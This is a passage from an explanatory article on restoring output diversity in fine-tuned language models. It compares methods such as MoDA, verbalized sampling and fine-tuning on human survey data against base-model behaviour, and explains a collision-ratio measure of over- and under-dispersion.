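| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.218 |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.695 |

Training mattered more than the role numbers, which had much less effect on the untrained model. The quality threshold also mattered, because accuracy in the model's different roles collapsed when researchers rewarded variety alone.

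MoDA's effect on quality was mixed. Average accuracy on general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without reasoning, but most of the gain came from two multiple-choice tests where the starting model had done badly. With reasoning, accuracy on school maths fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. On one creative benchmark, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 without reasoning and fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with it.

The starting model, Qwen3-8B, is called a "base" in the paper but is an assistant, so these results don't show how MoDA compares with a pure predictor. The reward also favours answers that differ from one another, whether or not they reflect how people would answer. In one example, the starting model recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, but the range was still narrow, and four had "night" in their titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night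 Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

A newer method, *PRISM* (2026), also trains models to produce variety on demand. It is meant partly as a starting point for further reinforcement learning, where more varied attempts give the model more successful solutions to learn from.

### Matching a target, and too much variety

More variety isn't always better. If 90% of people would answer yes, a model that says yes half the time is varied but wrong. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with a collision ratio:

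```
chance that two answers from the model match
─────────────────────────────────────────────
chance that two answers from people match
```

A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. If 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, two people give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that picks A 98% of the time then has a ratio of 1.85, and one that picks A half the time has a ratio of 0.96. But a model that picks A only 40% of the time has a ratio of exactly 1 even though it reverses the majority, so the ratio has to be read together with a measure of accuracy.

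Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen assistants on real answers to three large opinion surveys. They kept the ordinary next-token prediction objective and changed only the data. Three of the models began with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. With fewer examples, the model that began closest to 1 became more repetitive before it improved, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey.

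They then compared the models' Python programs with human programs for the same problems. Both Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human ones, while both Qwen models' programs were more varied. Fine-tuning on the human programs brought all four models closer to the human level of variety. The human programs had all passed their tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes. The same could be true of a base model whose samples look unusually diverse.

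The results fit Karouzos and colleagues' explanation that a model picks up narrowness from its SFT examples. Springer and colleagues likewise found that ordinary SFT on simple stories covering fewer topics led to stories on fewer topics. Someone with thousands of suitable human examples can therefore fix the problem with standard tools.

### How close these methods come to a base model

Only two of the main methods have been compared with a pure base model, and only verbalized sampling has been tested on widely used assistants:

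| Method | What the user needs | Compared with a base model | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | An API | Yes | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and others |
| Soft Preference Learning | Weights and preference data | No | Mistral 7B |
| Training with tags | Control of pretraining | Yes | Up to 2.5 billion parameters |
| MoDA | Weights and a reward model | No | 8 to 9 billion parameters |
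| Fine-tuning on target data | Weights and human examples | No | 2 to 4 billion parameters |

Training with tags probably preserves the most of what a base model learned, since it is designed to keep the model's choice of subjects while changing how it writes about them. But similar entropy scores don't prove that the two models choose the same subjects equally often. Verbalized sampling recovers some of the variety, and for short, familiar lists it can come close to the frequencies in web text. Soft Preference Learning and MoDA mainly make answers more different from one another. Fine-tuning on human data aims to match the distribution of answers from a particular group of people, which is often what a researcher wanted from a base model.

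A good prompt may now be enough for a writer who needs ten ideas or a developer who needs a few thousand varied exercises. Prompting an assistant works less well when each sample has to be independent, as in a simulation, because assistants tend to avoid repeats within a list, as they did with random numbers. A base model can produce each sample separately, without a list or a description of the distribution. It also remains simpler for long continuations, where a writer wants the text to branch at many points and can't ask for probabilities at each one.
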